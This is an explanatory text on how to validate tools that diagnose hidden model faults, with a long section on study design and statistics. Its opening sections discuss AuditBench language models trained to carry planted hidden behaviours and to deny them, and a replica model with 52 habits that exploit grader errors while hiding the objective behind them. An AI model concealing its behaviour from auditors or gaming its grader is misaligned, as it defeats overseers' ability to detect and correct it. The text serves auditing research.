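A model with a planted behaviour may also have oddities its makers didn't intend. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned their investigators' transcripts, they found that some models continued their own answers with an invented reply from the user. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, almost always with models that had the more effective training against admitting their behaviour. The cause was an error in the training data, which they corrected before retraining the affected models and repeating all their experiments. In the worst case, the share of answers with an invented reply fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false positives.

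The planted behaviour may also be too weak. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 models showed their behaviour more than the original Llama model did. They also released smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 of these against criteria they had set in advance, and only seven showed their behaviour clearly enough. If a tool misses the behaviour in one of the other six, the cause may be the model rather than the tool.

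Even a strong planted behaviour may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models narrowly on one behaviour at a time, and they note that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. A natural behaviour could develop gradually from many kinds of training data and leave less obvious traces.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere, 2026) used 61 small models to test how easily tools that read a model's internals could identify a planted behaviour. The result depended strongly on the training method, even after the researchers accounted for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. Identification was often harder when they mixed examples of the behaviour into a model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards.

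But narrow training can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reanalysed 19 of these models and found that many had lost some of their general ability. One method of reading internals worked better on the models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Wang, Bau and Wallace therefore recommend checking a test model's general abilities as well as its planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues did so for three corrected AuditBench models, which kept 95.4% of the original model's performance at following instructions but sometimes invented facts or wandered off topic.

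Both of these studies concern tools that read a model's internals. For black-box tools, the best evidence is the difference between two success rates in AuditBench, where the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents but only about 31% on models trained on conversations.

### Later tools tested on AuditBench

Other researchers have since tested their own tools on AuditBench, and one result changes the comparison between black-box tools and those that use a model's internals. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new version of honesty steering. On models trained on documents, investigators who used it succeeded in about 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 35% to 39% for the original version and 42% to 44% with no steering. This roughly matches AuditBench's best black-box tool on such models.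 The original version's poor result was therefore due to its implementation rather than a limit of honesty steering itself.

The new steering tool's results don't include models trained on conversations, which remain harder to audit. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) found that one way of comparing a model's weights with the original model's greatly improved results on models trained on documents, but hardly helped on models trained on conversations. A developer who tested a tool only on models trained on documents could easily overestimate how well it works.

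Results from different papers are also hard to compare. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) improved a self-description tool by 4.7 percentage points on AuditBench's smaller models, but they measured how often the model described its behaviour correctly, without an investigator. The 59% for introspection adapters was measured with an investigator, but Shenoy and colleagues compared it with an earlier figure of 53% for AuditBench's best tool. The latest version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for its best tool, so someone would have to run both tools on the corrected models to see which is better.

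Success also depends on what counts as finding the behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tried their add-on on a replica of the model from Anthropic's 2025 game, which has 52 known habits that exploit the grader's errors. The model disclosed 16 of them with the add-on and two without it, but it never mentioned the objective behind them, which was to get high scores from the grader. A developer who trained away those 16 habits might leave the objective in place.

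## Confirming a diagnosis on new data and by repair

The user of an ordinary model has no planted behaviour to compare a diagnosis with, but she can still test the diagnosis. If a tool leads her to think a detector fails in snow, she can measure the detector's accuracy on new snow photographs. She can also edit the photographs or retrain the detector and see whether the errors go away.

### The performance gap

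The first step is to write the diagnosis as a description that someone else could apply to a photograph, such as "taken in snow". Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, call this a hypothesis and test it with the performance gap. If D is the whole dataset and Φ is the set of all instances in D that fit the description,

gap(Φ) = accuracy on D − accuracy on Φ.

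They count a hypothesis as correct if the gap is more than 20 percentage points.

Suppose stop-sign detector A gets 95% of new photographs right, but only 32 of 50 new snow photographs (64%). The gap is 31 points, so the hypothesis passes. The failure is almost certainly real, but 50 photographs are too few to measure its size precisely. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy in snow runs from 50% to 76%, so the gap could be anywhere from 19 to 45 points.

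The gap also depends on how common the group is, because D includes Φ. If a share s of the instances fit the description,

gap(Φ) = (1 − s) × (accuracy on the other instances − accuracy on Φ).

A model might be 60% accurate on a group and 90% accurate on everything else. The gap between its overall accuracy and its accuracy on the group is 27 points if the group makes up a tenth of the data, but only 15 points if it makes up half, so the same failure would exceed the 20-point threshold in one dataset but not the other. Comparing the group directly with the other instances is safer.

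### Fifteen students and 180 hypotheses

Johnson and colleagues used the gap to measure how often people reach correct hypotheses with slice discovery tools. They trained a network to detect objects in COCO photographs, without planting any faults. They then ran Domino and PlaneSpot, the clustering methods described earlier, on photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each tool returned four slices per object, for a total of 40. As a baseline, the researchers made 20 more groups by picking errors at random.

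Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, a student saw 20 images with the errors marked, described where the model seemed to fail, and selected the images that fit the description. Three students looked at each group, which gave 180 hypotheses.

To test a hypothesis, the researchers had CLIP rank the images of that object by similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fit. They found fewer than 15 such images for 44 hypotheses, so they tested only the other 136.

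| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Images that fit the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The standard errors are about seven or eight points, but they treat the hypotheses as independent even though three students described each group, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The baseline shows that people can be right about a third of the time without any tool, so a tool that led to 40% correct hypotheses would have added very little.

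Many earlier studies judged a slice by its coherence, meaning how many of its images fit one description. Here, coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct (rank correlation 0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fit the description, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two tools. The likely reason is the selection effect from the "zebras with people" example, since images chosen for their errors can still have a lot in common.

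The students also interpreted the same images differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions. The results of testing such a tool with a single user therefore depend partly on who that user is.

Two details of the test probably made some hypotheses look better than they were. First, the researchers compared each group with only the 100 images of the object that CLIP ranked closest to a phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". They reasoned that CLIP tends to rank clear, typical pictures higher, so both samples should have the same bias. But the network detected broccoli in 88% of those 100 images and in only 58% of all broccoli images. A group with 65% accuracy would therefore have a gap of 23 points and count as a failure, although the network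 does better on it than on broccoli in general. When the researchers compared groups with the whole class, fewer hypotheses passed, but their main conclusions held.

Second, the test images came from the same collection that the tools had searched, so they could include the errors that had suggested the hypothesis.

### Collecting every instance that fits the description

To calculate the gap exactly, the user needs every instance that fits the description, not just the failures (as with the zebras) or the most typical ones (as with the broccoli). Finding them by reading the whole dataset takes a long time.

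*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes SemSlicer, a tool that uses language models to find the texts that match a user's criterion. For example, a user can enter "Muslim" to check whether a toxicity filter makes more mistakes on comments about Muslims. In the best automated version, GPT-4 labels eight example comments, and then a smaller and cheaper model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers a yes-or-no question about every comment in the dataset. Neither model is told whether the filter was right, so the selection effect can't return at this stage.

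Keyword search is much less thorough. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location. Searching for a longer list of words, which the researchers wrote after reading 30% of those reviews, found 65%.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members they already knew. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

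F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The average was 71.6% for the best automated version and 75.9% when one of the researchers helped write the question. The automated version did worse on rare slices, scoring 97% on book reviews, which made up 61% of their dataset, but only 30% on comments that mention men, which made up 2.5% of theirs. Some of these errors may be faults in the reference labels. The researchers read 40 comments that SemSlicer had supposedly included by mistake, and judged that 24 belonged in the slice and that human annotators had missed them.

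Even an imperfect slice can confirm a failure. The tested models did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 slices, and SemSlicer's versions of all seven led to the same conclusion. Wrongly included comments usually pull a slice's accuracy towards the average, which makes the gap smaller. For comments that mention women, the gap was 6.2 points with the human labels and 4.1 with SemSlicer's.

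However, SemSlicer produced one false alarm. A hate speech classifier was 70.6% accurate on posts about gay people, slightly above its average, but 63.8% accurate on SemSlicer's version of that slice. A user who finds a gap this way should therefore read random samples of both the texts that the language model included in the slice and those it left out.

She can afford to check this way because the rest is cheap. Yang and colleagues estimate that sorting 6,000 comments automatically costs $1.69, compared with $432 for paid annotators. The harder part may be deciding what the description means. One researcher who tried SemSlicer wanted texts about unequal power but asked for texts about gender, and got many that merely contained words like "he" or "she". It is best to settle such questions on a few examples before looking at the model's accuracy.

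### Failures that somebody has already documented

New data can confirm one diagnosis, but a user may also want to know whether the tool finds natural failures in general. One way to check is to run the tool on a model with a failure that others have already established.

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious spot on the skin with purple ink, and *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affects a skin cancer classifier approved for medical use in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked photographs.

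| Photographs | False alarms on 107 harmless moles | Melanomas missed, of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 17 | 1 |
| With ink | 58 | 0 |
| With ink cropped out | 3 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that ink causes false alarms, because the moles were the same and the ink was the intended difference. The cropped photographs are harder to interpret because they led to fewer false alarms than photographs that had never contained ink, so cropping must have changed something else. The study plausibly suggests that the classifier learned to rely on ink because most marked spots in its training data were melanomas, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

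A diagnostic tool would pass this test if someone who knew nothing about the ink used it on the classifier and identified the ink as the problem. The 2019 study doesn't provide such a result. Its heat maps did point to the ink, but the researchers had drawn the ink themselves because they suspected it. *DISSECT* (2021) describes a tool that detected a skin classifier's reliance on surgical markings, but its builders had planted this fault. They were inspired by the real failure and added the markings to synthetic training images, so they already knew what the tool should find.

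Prior knowledge can also influence a diagnosis less visibly. Zhang and colleagues gave a short description of each task to the language model in their slice discovery tool, GH-ESD. For the Waterbirds dataset, where classifiers rely on the background, they mentioned that the images were made by pasting birds onto different backgrounds. GH-ESD got a perfect precision-at-10 on this dataset, but the description had given the language model a strong hint.

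A language model that has read about the ink could also suggest it for any skin classifier without seeing any of the classifier's outputs. The simplest control is to ask the language model for its guesses before it sees any results, and credit the tool only with what it finds beyond those guesses. People can also draw on prior knowledge. In the user studies by Adebayo and colleagues, telling participants about possible spurious features changed some of their ratings.

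The documented answer may be incomplete. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) reports that a network trained on skin images seemed to respond to oval outlines rather than to ink itself. Ink can form an oval, but so can dark corners, gel bubbles or the edge of a large mole. If the commercial classifier works the same way, a tool that reported "oval outlines" would be more accurate than one that reported "ink", but a grader who accepted only the documented answer would mark it wrong.

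Two resources make such tests easier to run:

- Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, provide masks that show where ink, rulers, hair and dark edges appear in a large public set of skin images.
- *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) uses images from Heidelberg University that show the same spots plain, with surgical markings and with added rulers.

The matched images are more useful than the masks for testing causes, because a mask shows where the ink is but not whether a model uses it. A heat map doesn't reliably show this either. *CAMEO* (2026) notes that one popular method consistently highlights a ruler in the corner of skin images because it responds strongly to sharp edges.

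A documented failure is also a fair test only if the tool's data reveal it. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports that many pictures of cartons in the training data of ImageNet, a standard image collection, have a Chinese watermark. None of the carton pictures in its test data do. A tool given only the test pictures of cartons could report that the network ResNet-50 does badly on them (48% accuracy, against 76% overall), but it could not identify the watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered the network's overall accuracy from 76% to 49% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points.

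### Changing the suspected feature

The ink and watermark experiments changed the input and left the model unchanged. Changing the input is often the easiest way to test a cause, and it works on closed models. The user also needs a control edit that changes the picture by a similar amount without altering the suspected feature.

Here is what she might find if she edited 100 new snow photographs and ran detector A on each version.

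| Version | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 |
| Snow removed from the sign | 37 |
| Snow removed from the line on the road | 9 |
| Snow removed from an equal area of grass | 39 |

These results would suggest that A fails because snow hides the line, not because white patches hide the sign's red. The last row is the control. If removing snow from the grass had also reduced the errors to 9, the detector might do better with less snow anywhere in the picture.

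The edited photographs should also look realistic. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) studies skin images in which coloured patches appear beside some harmless moles but no cancers. The researchers covered the patches with skin copied from elsewhere, which looks more natural than a grey square. They then used ten cleaned images to make a classifier rely less on the patches.

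### Why a successful repair is not proof

A user can also test a diagnosis by repairing the model and keeping the test data the same. Zhang and colleagues tried this after GH-ESD flagged bicycles partly hidden by a person as a weakness of an object detector. They retrained the detector in two ways and measured its average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the detector finds more bicycles and makes fewer false detections.

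| Training | Average precision on bicycles |
|---|---|
| No repair | 27.2 |
| Further training on all bicycle images | 28.6 |
| Further training weighted using the diagnosis | 33.6 |

The second row is a useful control because it shows that further training alone brought only a small gain. But besides using the diagnosis, the weighted version had a learning rate five times higher, so each training step changed the detector more. That could account for some or all of the extra five points.

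The weighting may not have worked as intended either. It was supposed to give more weight to groups with larger errors as training went on. But with the published settings, training took about 2,000 steps, so a group whose error measure stayed one unit above another's would have ended up with only about 2% more weight. The method also started by giving equal weight to every combination of object class and hidden-bicycle label. This may have helped the detector with bicycles whether or not a person was in front of them.

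Zhang and colleagues report scores only for all bicycles together, so it is unclear whether the detector improved on the hidden ones. A good control would keep the learning rate and the weighting method but shuffle the labels that say which images contain a hidden bicycle. If the score still rose to about 33.6, the gain would not be evidence for the diagnosis.

The same problem affected the bicycle rental study, where the Manifold user added features and stacked models at the same time. A sham repair avoids this problem. It is as similar as possible to the real repair but targets something the diagnosis doesn't mention, as when Shrestha and colleagues trained on irrelevant image regions. For detector A, the results might look like this.

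| Photographs added to the training data | Accuracy on new snow photographs | Accuracy on other new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 99% |
| 500 chosen at random | 70% | 99% |
| 500 taken in snow | 88% | 99% |

Accuracy in snow rose by 28 points after the real repair and by 10 after the sham one, so the choice of snow photographs accounts for about 18 of the 28 points. The user should repeat each version with several random seeds.

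This control supports the claim that snow matters, but doesn't show why. The added photographs contain both partly covered signs and buried road lines, so they could have fixed either problem. To test which one mattered, the user could add snow photographs with clean signs and buried lines in one version, and photographs with partly covered signs and visible lines in another. If only the first version works, the buried lines are the better explanation.

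Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to a proper comparison because it used the same repair method each time. They used the results of three slice discovery tools to repair a classifier that detects blond hair in photographs of faces. Afterwards, accuracy on the worst group was 88% with GH-ESD, 83% with Domino and 60% with an older tool called FACTS, so the choice of images clearly affected the result. Yet Domino and FACTS had the same precision-at-10 on this dataset (0.90), so that score did not predict how useful their findings were for repair.

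The table of results doesn't include the unrepaired classifier or a repair with randomly chosen images, so it can't show how much of the 88% is due to the diagnosis or whether the repair with FACTS helped. On Waterbirds, the three tools' results were between 89% and 90%, too close to tell apart.

### When a repair makes another fault worse

A repair can work as intended and still leave the model worse in other ways. Li and colleagues made a dataset of city cars, such as sedans, and country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, 95% of the cars had a matching background, and 95% had a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car. The researchers repaired the classifier trained on this data by balancing the data for the background, the object or both. The last three columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a cue doesn't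 match the car.

| Training data | Ordinary accuracy | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not balanced | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced for background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced for object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced for both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing the background stopped the classifier from relying on it, but made it rely much more on the object. A user who had diagnosed reliance on the background would be right, and if she tested only the background, the repair would look completely successful. The repair even helped in the hardest case, where neither cue matched, but it tripled the loss when only the object was unusual. Balancing both cues removed most of the problem but greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

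The researchers found similar effects on ImageNet, but some of that evidence is weaker. For example, training on pictures with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the six-point increase represents three images.

A repair can also leave a second fault untouched. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) trained a skin cancer network to ignore the coloured patches beside harmless moles. The training worked, but heat maps suggested that both the repaired and the unrepaired network used rulers, which appeared in roughly 13% of the cancer images and 5% of the others. Since heat maps can highlight a ruler simply because it has sharp edges, a better test would be to add rulers to images without them and see whether the cancer scores rise. A user can run the same test before and after a repair for every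 other feature she suspects, and include images in which several of these features are unusual at once.

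## Designing a validation study

Many of the studies described so far lack a control that would have been easy to include, such as a model without a fault or a random baseline. These are easier to add before the tool runs than afterwards. Suppose a road agency has to approve stop-sign detectors from many suppliers. A company offers it a tool that flags detectors relying on something other than the sign, and the agency wants to know how far to trust the flags.

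### Building the test models

The agency starts by writing down the tool's claim precisely enough that a result could contradict it, which also limits what evaluators can later say they have shown. "Finds hidden weaknesses" is too vague. A better version is "Given 2,000 labelled photographs and a detector's answers, the tool flags the detector if adding or removing some nearby feature changes more than 10% of its answers, and it names the feature." *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), gives similar advice for automated tests of language models.

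Next, the agency chooses faults like those it fears detectors will have in use. It uses accident reports to pick ten features that a detector might wrongly rely on, such as the white line on the road or the post that holds the sign. Some of the faults should be mild. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when medical researchers recruit patients and healthy people separately, the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the healthy people the "healthiest of the healthy". This makes a test look more accurate than it is. A detector that misses every sign without a white line would be a similarly easy case for the tool.

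The agency then plants each fault in three ways, which gives 30 faulty detectors:

- It trains a detector on photographs in which the feature nearly always appears beside a stop sign.
- It mislabels photographs in which a stop sign appears without the feature.
- It takes a sound detector and trains it further on a small, biased set.

If the agency plants every fault by the same method, it might measure only how well the tool detects faults planted that way. In AuditBench, success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Each detector here has one fault for simplicity, but a fuller study would include detectors with several faults, which Plumb and colleagues found harder to diagnose.

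The agency must also confirm that each detector learned its fault. It edits new photographs to add or remove the feature and counts how many of the detector's answers change. Sheshadri and colleagues ran a similar check with 50 test scenarios per model. If 10% or fewer of the answers change, the agency retrains the detector before running the tool. Retraining later would let the tool's results influence which detectors stay in the study.

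Finally, the agency trains ten clean detectors on photographs in which the ten features are equally common with and without a stop sign. These detectors may still have faults that nobody planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence programme on detecting backdoors, which found that models often pick up exploitable shortcuts on their own. The agency therefore runs the editing test for all ten features on the clean detectors too. If the tool flags a clean detector and names a feature outside the ten, the agency tests that feature before counting the result as a false alarm.

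### Rules to settle in advance

The agency needs a rule for what counts as finding a fault. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compares a tool's findings with 24 known defects in a benchmark. Three LLM judges counted 20, 19 and 17 exact matches. With partial matches included, the totals were 23 or 24. The same output could therefore give a discovery rate from 71% to 100%, depending on the judge and on whether partial matches count.

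In the example, the tool counts as finding a fault only if it flags the detector and names the planted feature. With 40 detectors, people can score every result themselves. Neither the scorers nor whoever runs the tool should know which detectors are clean.

Larger studies may need an LLM judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations in which statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores produced too many false positives, even when the judge agreed closely with people. One remedy is to have people score a random sample of the results and use it to correct the judge's average:

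corrected rate = judge's rate on all results + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the sample.

If the judge accepts 70% of all results, but accepts 72% of the sample where people accept 62%, the corrected rate is 60%.

The number of guesses also needs a limit. If each wrong guess has a chance p of matching the planted fault by luck, and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one lucky match in k guesses is

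1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Guesses allowed | Chance of a lucky match, if p = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

The agency allows one guess. With ten guesses, a tool that recognises half of the faults would appear to find 70% of them, because it would also get 40% of the other half right by chance.

If the company wants to adjust its tool before the test, the agency can give it a few extra detectors with other faults and keep the 40 test detectors to itself.

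The study also needs a simple baseline, run on the same detectors. For each of 20 common objects, a short program could compare the detector's error rate on photographs with and without the object, and flag the detector if the largest gap exceeds a fixed limit. A tool that needs more resources should outperform this baseline.

All these decisions belong in a dated plan. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) recommends filing the plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting any data and explaining every departure from it in the final report. Evaluators can still run unplanned analyses, as long as they label them as unplanned.

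### Thirty faulty detectors and ten clean ones

Suppose these are the results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty detectors | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Clean detectors | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The tool flagged 24 of the 30 faulty detectors and identified the right feature for each, so its discovery rate is 80%. It also flagged 3 of the 10 clean detectors, so its false alarm rate is 30%.

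Both figures need a confidence interval. The usual formula works badly for small samples. If the tool had flagged none of the ten clean detectors, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the agency could be certain. Even with 100 results, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that supposedly 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in their simulations. They recommend the Wilson interval as one alternative. For a share p of n results, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence,

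centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²).

For the discovery rate, p is 0.8 and n is 30:

centre = (0.8 + 0.064) / 1.128 = 0.766

half-width = 1.96 / 1.128 × √(0.00533 + 0.00107) = 0.139.

The interval therefore runs from 63% to 90%. For the false alarm rate, p is 0.3 and n is 10:

centre = (0.3 + 0.192) / 1.384 = 0.356

half-width = 1.96 / 1.384 × √(0.021 + 0.0096) = 0.248.

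This interval runs from 11% to 60%, so the agency has learned little about false alarms. Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics for fewer than 15 results.

The interval for the discovery rate may also be too narrow, because the 30 detectors contain only ten distinct faults, each in three versions. If the tool found eight of the faults in all three versions and the other two in none, the study would be closer to a test of ten independent detectors than of 30. The interval for 8 out of 10 runs from 49% to 94%.

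The comparison with the baseline is also uncertain. Suppose the tool finds 24 of the 30 faults and the baseline finds 18, including 15 that the tool also finds. The tool alone then finds nine faults and the baseline alone finds three. The mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.09, so even a lead of 80% to 60% could be due to chance in a study of this size.

### What a flag means in use

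The agency mainly wants to know how likely a flagged detector is to have a fault. That depends on how common such faults are. Suppose one real detector in ten has one. Of 1,000 detectors:

1. 100 have a fault, and the tool flags 80% of them, which is 80.
2. 900 are clean, and the tool flags 30% of them, which is 270.
3. The tool flags 350 in total, and 80 / 350 is about 23%.

More than three quarters of the flags would be false. The share of correct flags would range from 10% to 48%, depending on where the two rates fall within their intervals.

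In the study, 24 of the 27 flags were right (89%), but only because the agency had made three quarters of the detectors faulty. The company could truthfully advertise a false discovery rate of 11%, although the rate in use would be 77%. Some medical studies have the same limitation. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that researchers who recruit patients and controls separately can't calculate directly from their results how likely someone with a positive result is to be ill.

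The tool could still be useful for a first check. Of the 650 detectors it doesn't flag, 20 have a fault, or about 3%. If the agency examined only the 350 flagged detectors by hand, it would find 80 of the 100 faults. Whether the agency can accept missing the other 20 depends on what the detectors are for.

Even these figures hold only if the tool performs as well in use as it did in the study. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for reporting studies of medical tests, notes that a test's error rates vary between settings. The agency should therefore run the study on the kind of photographs it will use later.

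### How many clean models are enough

The agency might repeat the study with 30 clean detectors and get no false alarms. If the true false alarm rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)³⁰. For f = 10%, that is about 4%, so a rate of nearly 10% is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of clean detectors.

The table shows the limit for different numbers of clean models, and how often a flag would be right if the true rate equaled that limit. It again assumes that one detector in ten has a fault and that the tool finds 80% of these faults.

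| Clean models, none flagged | False alarm rate could be as high as | Flags that would then be right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 48% |
| 100 | 3% | 75% |
| 300 | 1% | 90% |

When faults are rare, a study therefore needs many more clean models than faulty ones. If 300 is too many to train, the agency can use fewer and state the limit, but it shouldn't describe the tool as free of false alarms.

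### Changing the design for other tools

For a tool that compares two models, each test case is a pair of models. A faulty pair has a planted difference, and a clean pair can be a model and a retrained copy of it. The tool should also have to identify which model has the planted behaviour, for which the baseline is the 50% accuracy of guessing. The validator should avoid reusing models to make more pairs. Ten models can form 45 pairs, but the results are not independent, because one unusual model affects nine of those pairs.

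An attribution tool returns numbers instead of a flag, so the validator needs a rule to convert them. For example, a detector could count as flagged if the white line gets more than a certain share of the total attribution. The validator chooses the cut-off using separate models. The validator must also run the clean detectors on photographs that contain the line, because some attribution methods highlight a conspicuous feature even when the model doesn't rely on it.

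*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests running the method on networks with random weights as another control. The validator measures how well the attributions match the effects of real edits, first for the trained detector and then for, say, 99 random networks. If the trained detector scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/100. This shows only that the match is better than random computation would produce, so this control doesn't replace the clean detectors.

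Outsiders usually can't choose how to retrain a closed language model, but they can use an instruction to plant a behaviour, such as the brand recommendation suggested earlier. The control is the same model with a harmless instruction of similar length. Both need several runs, which together count as one test case. The validator should record the model's version and the date, since the company may change the model later.

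Instructions and training can affect a model differently, so the validator can also train faults into open models and report those results separately. If the tool uses a language model as an investigator, the list of faults should stay private.

A result for one kind of model may not apply to another. Reese and colleagues report that backdoor detectors that worked on images often failed on text. The road agency's study would therefore provide little evidence of how well the same tool works on a chatbot.

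### Reading someone else's validation study

Medical researchers have had reporting guidelines for such studies since 2003. The list by Bossuyt and colleagues has 30 items, and many of them apply to diagnostic tools for models with little change:

- what the tool is for
- how the authors chose the faults and the test models
- the rule for a positive result, and whether they fixed it in advance
- whether the people who ran the tool or scored its output knew the answers
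- the number of models and the reason for it
- a table of flagged and unflagged models, both faulty and clean
- every rate with its confidence interval
- where to find the original plan

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends the list to medical AI with 18 new or changed items. One item in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* is whether the condition is as common in the data as it would be in use. Checking this would have exposed the company's misleading 11%.

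A buyer can often recognise a weak study from what its report leaves out.

| Shortcut | How it looks in the report | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| No clean models | A "success rate" but no false alarm rate | A tool that flags every model would score 100% |
| One type of fault | Many models, all made with the same recipe | The tool may detect only the effects of that recipe |
| The tool's authors judge success | Phrases such as "we inspected the findings", with no independent scorer | Generous scoring of near misses |
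| Only average scores | One overall figure | A rate of 80% could be 100%, 100% and 40% for three ways of planting the fault |
| No baseline | Comparisons only with the authors' earlier versions, or with nothing | A short program might do as well |

Reviewers of medical studies who use QUADAS-3, a checklist described on the University of Bristol's website, define the ideal study for their question before they judge the published ones. Before opening a seller's report, a buyer can likewise decide which faults and how many clean models she would want in the study. This makes it easier to notice what is missing.

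If the report gives only percentages, a reader should ask for the four counts behind them: how many faulty models the tool flagged and missed, and how many clean models it flagged and passed. With those counts and her estimate of how common the fault is, she can calculate the uncertainty intervals and the share of flags that would be correct for her own models.
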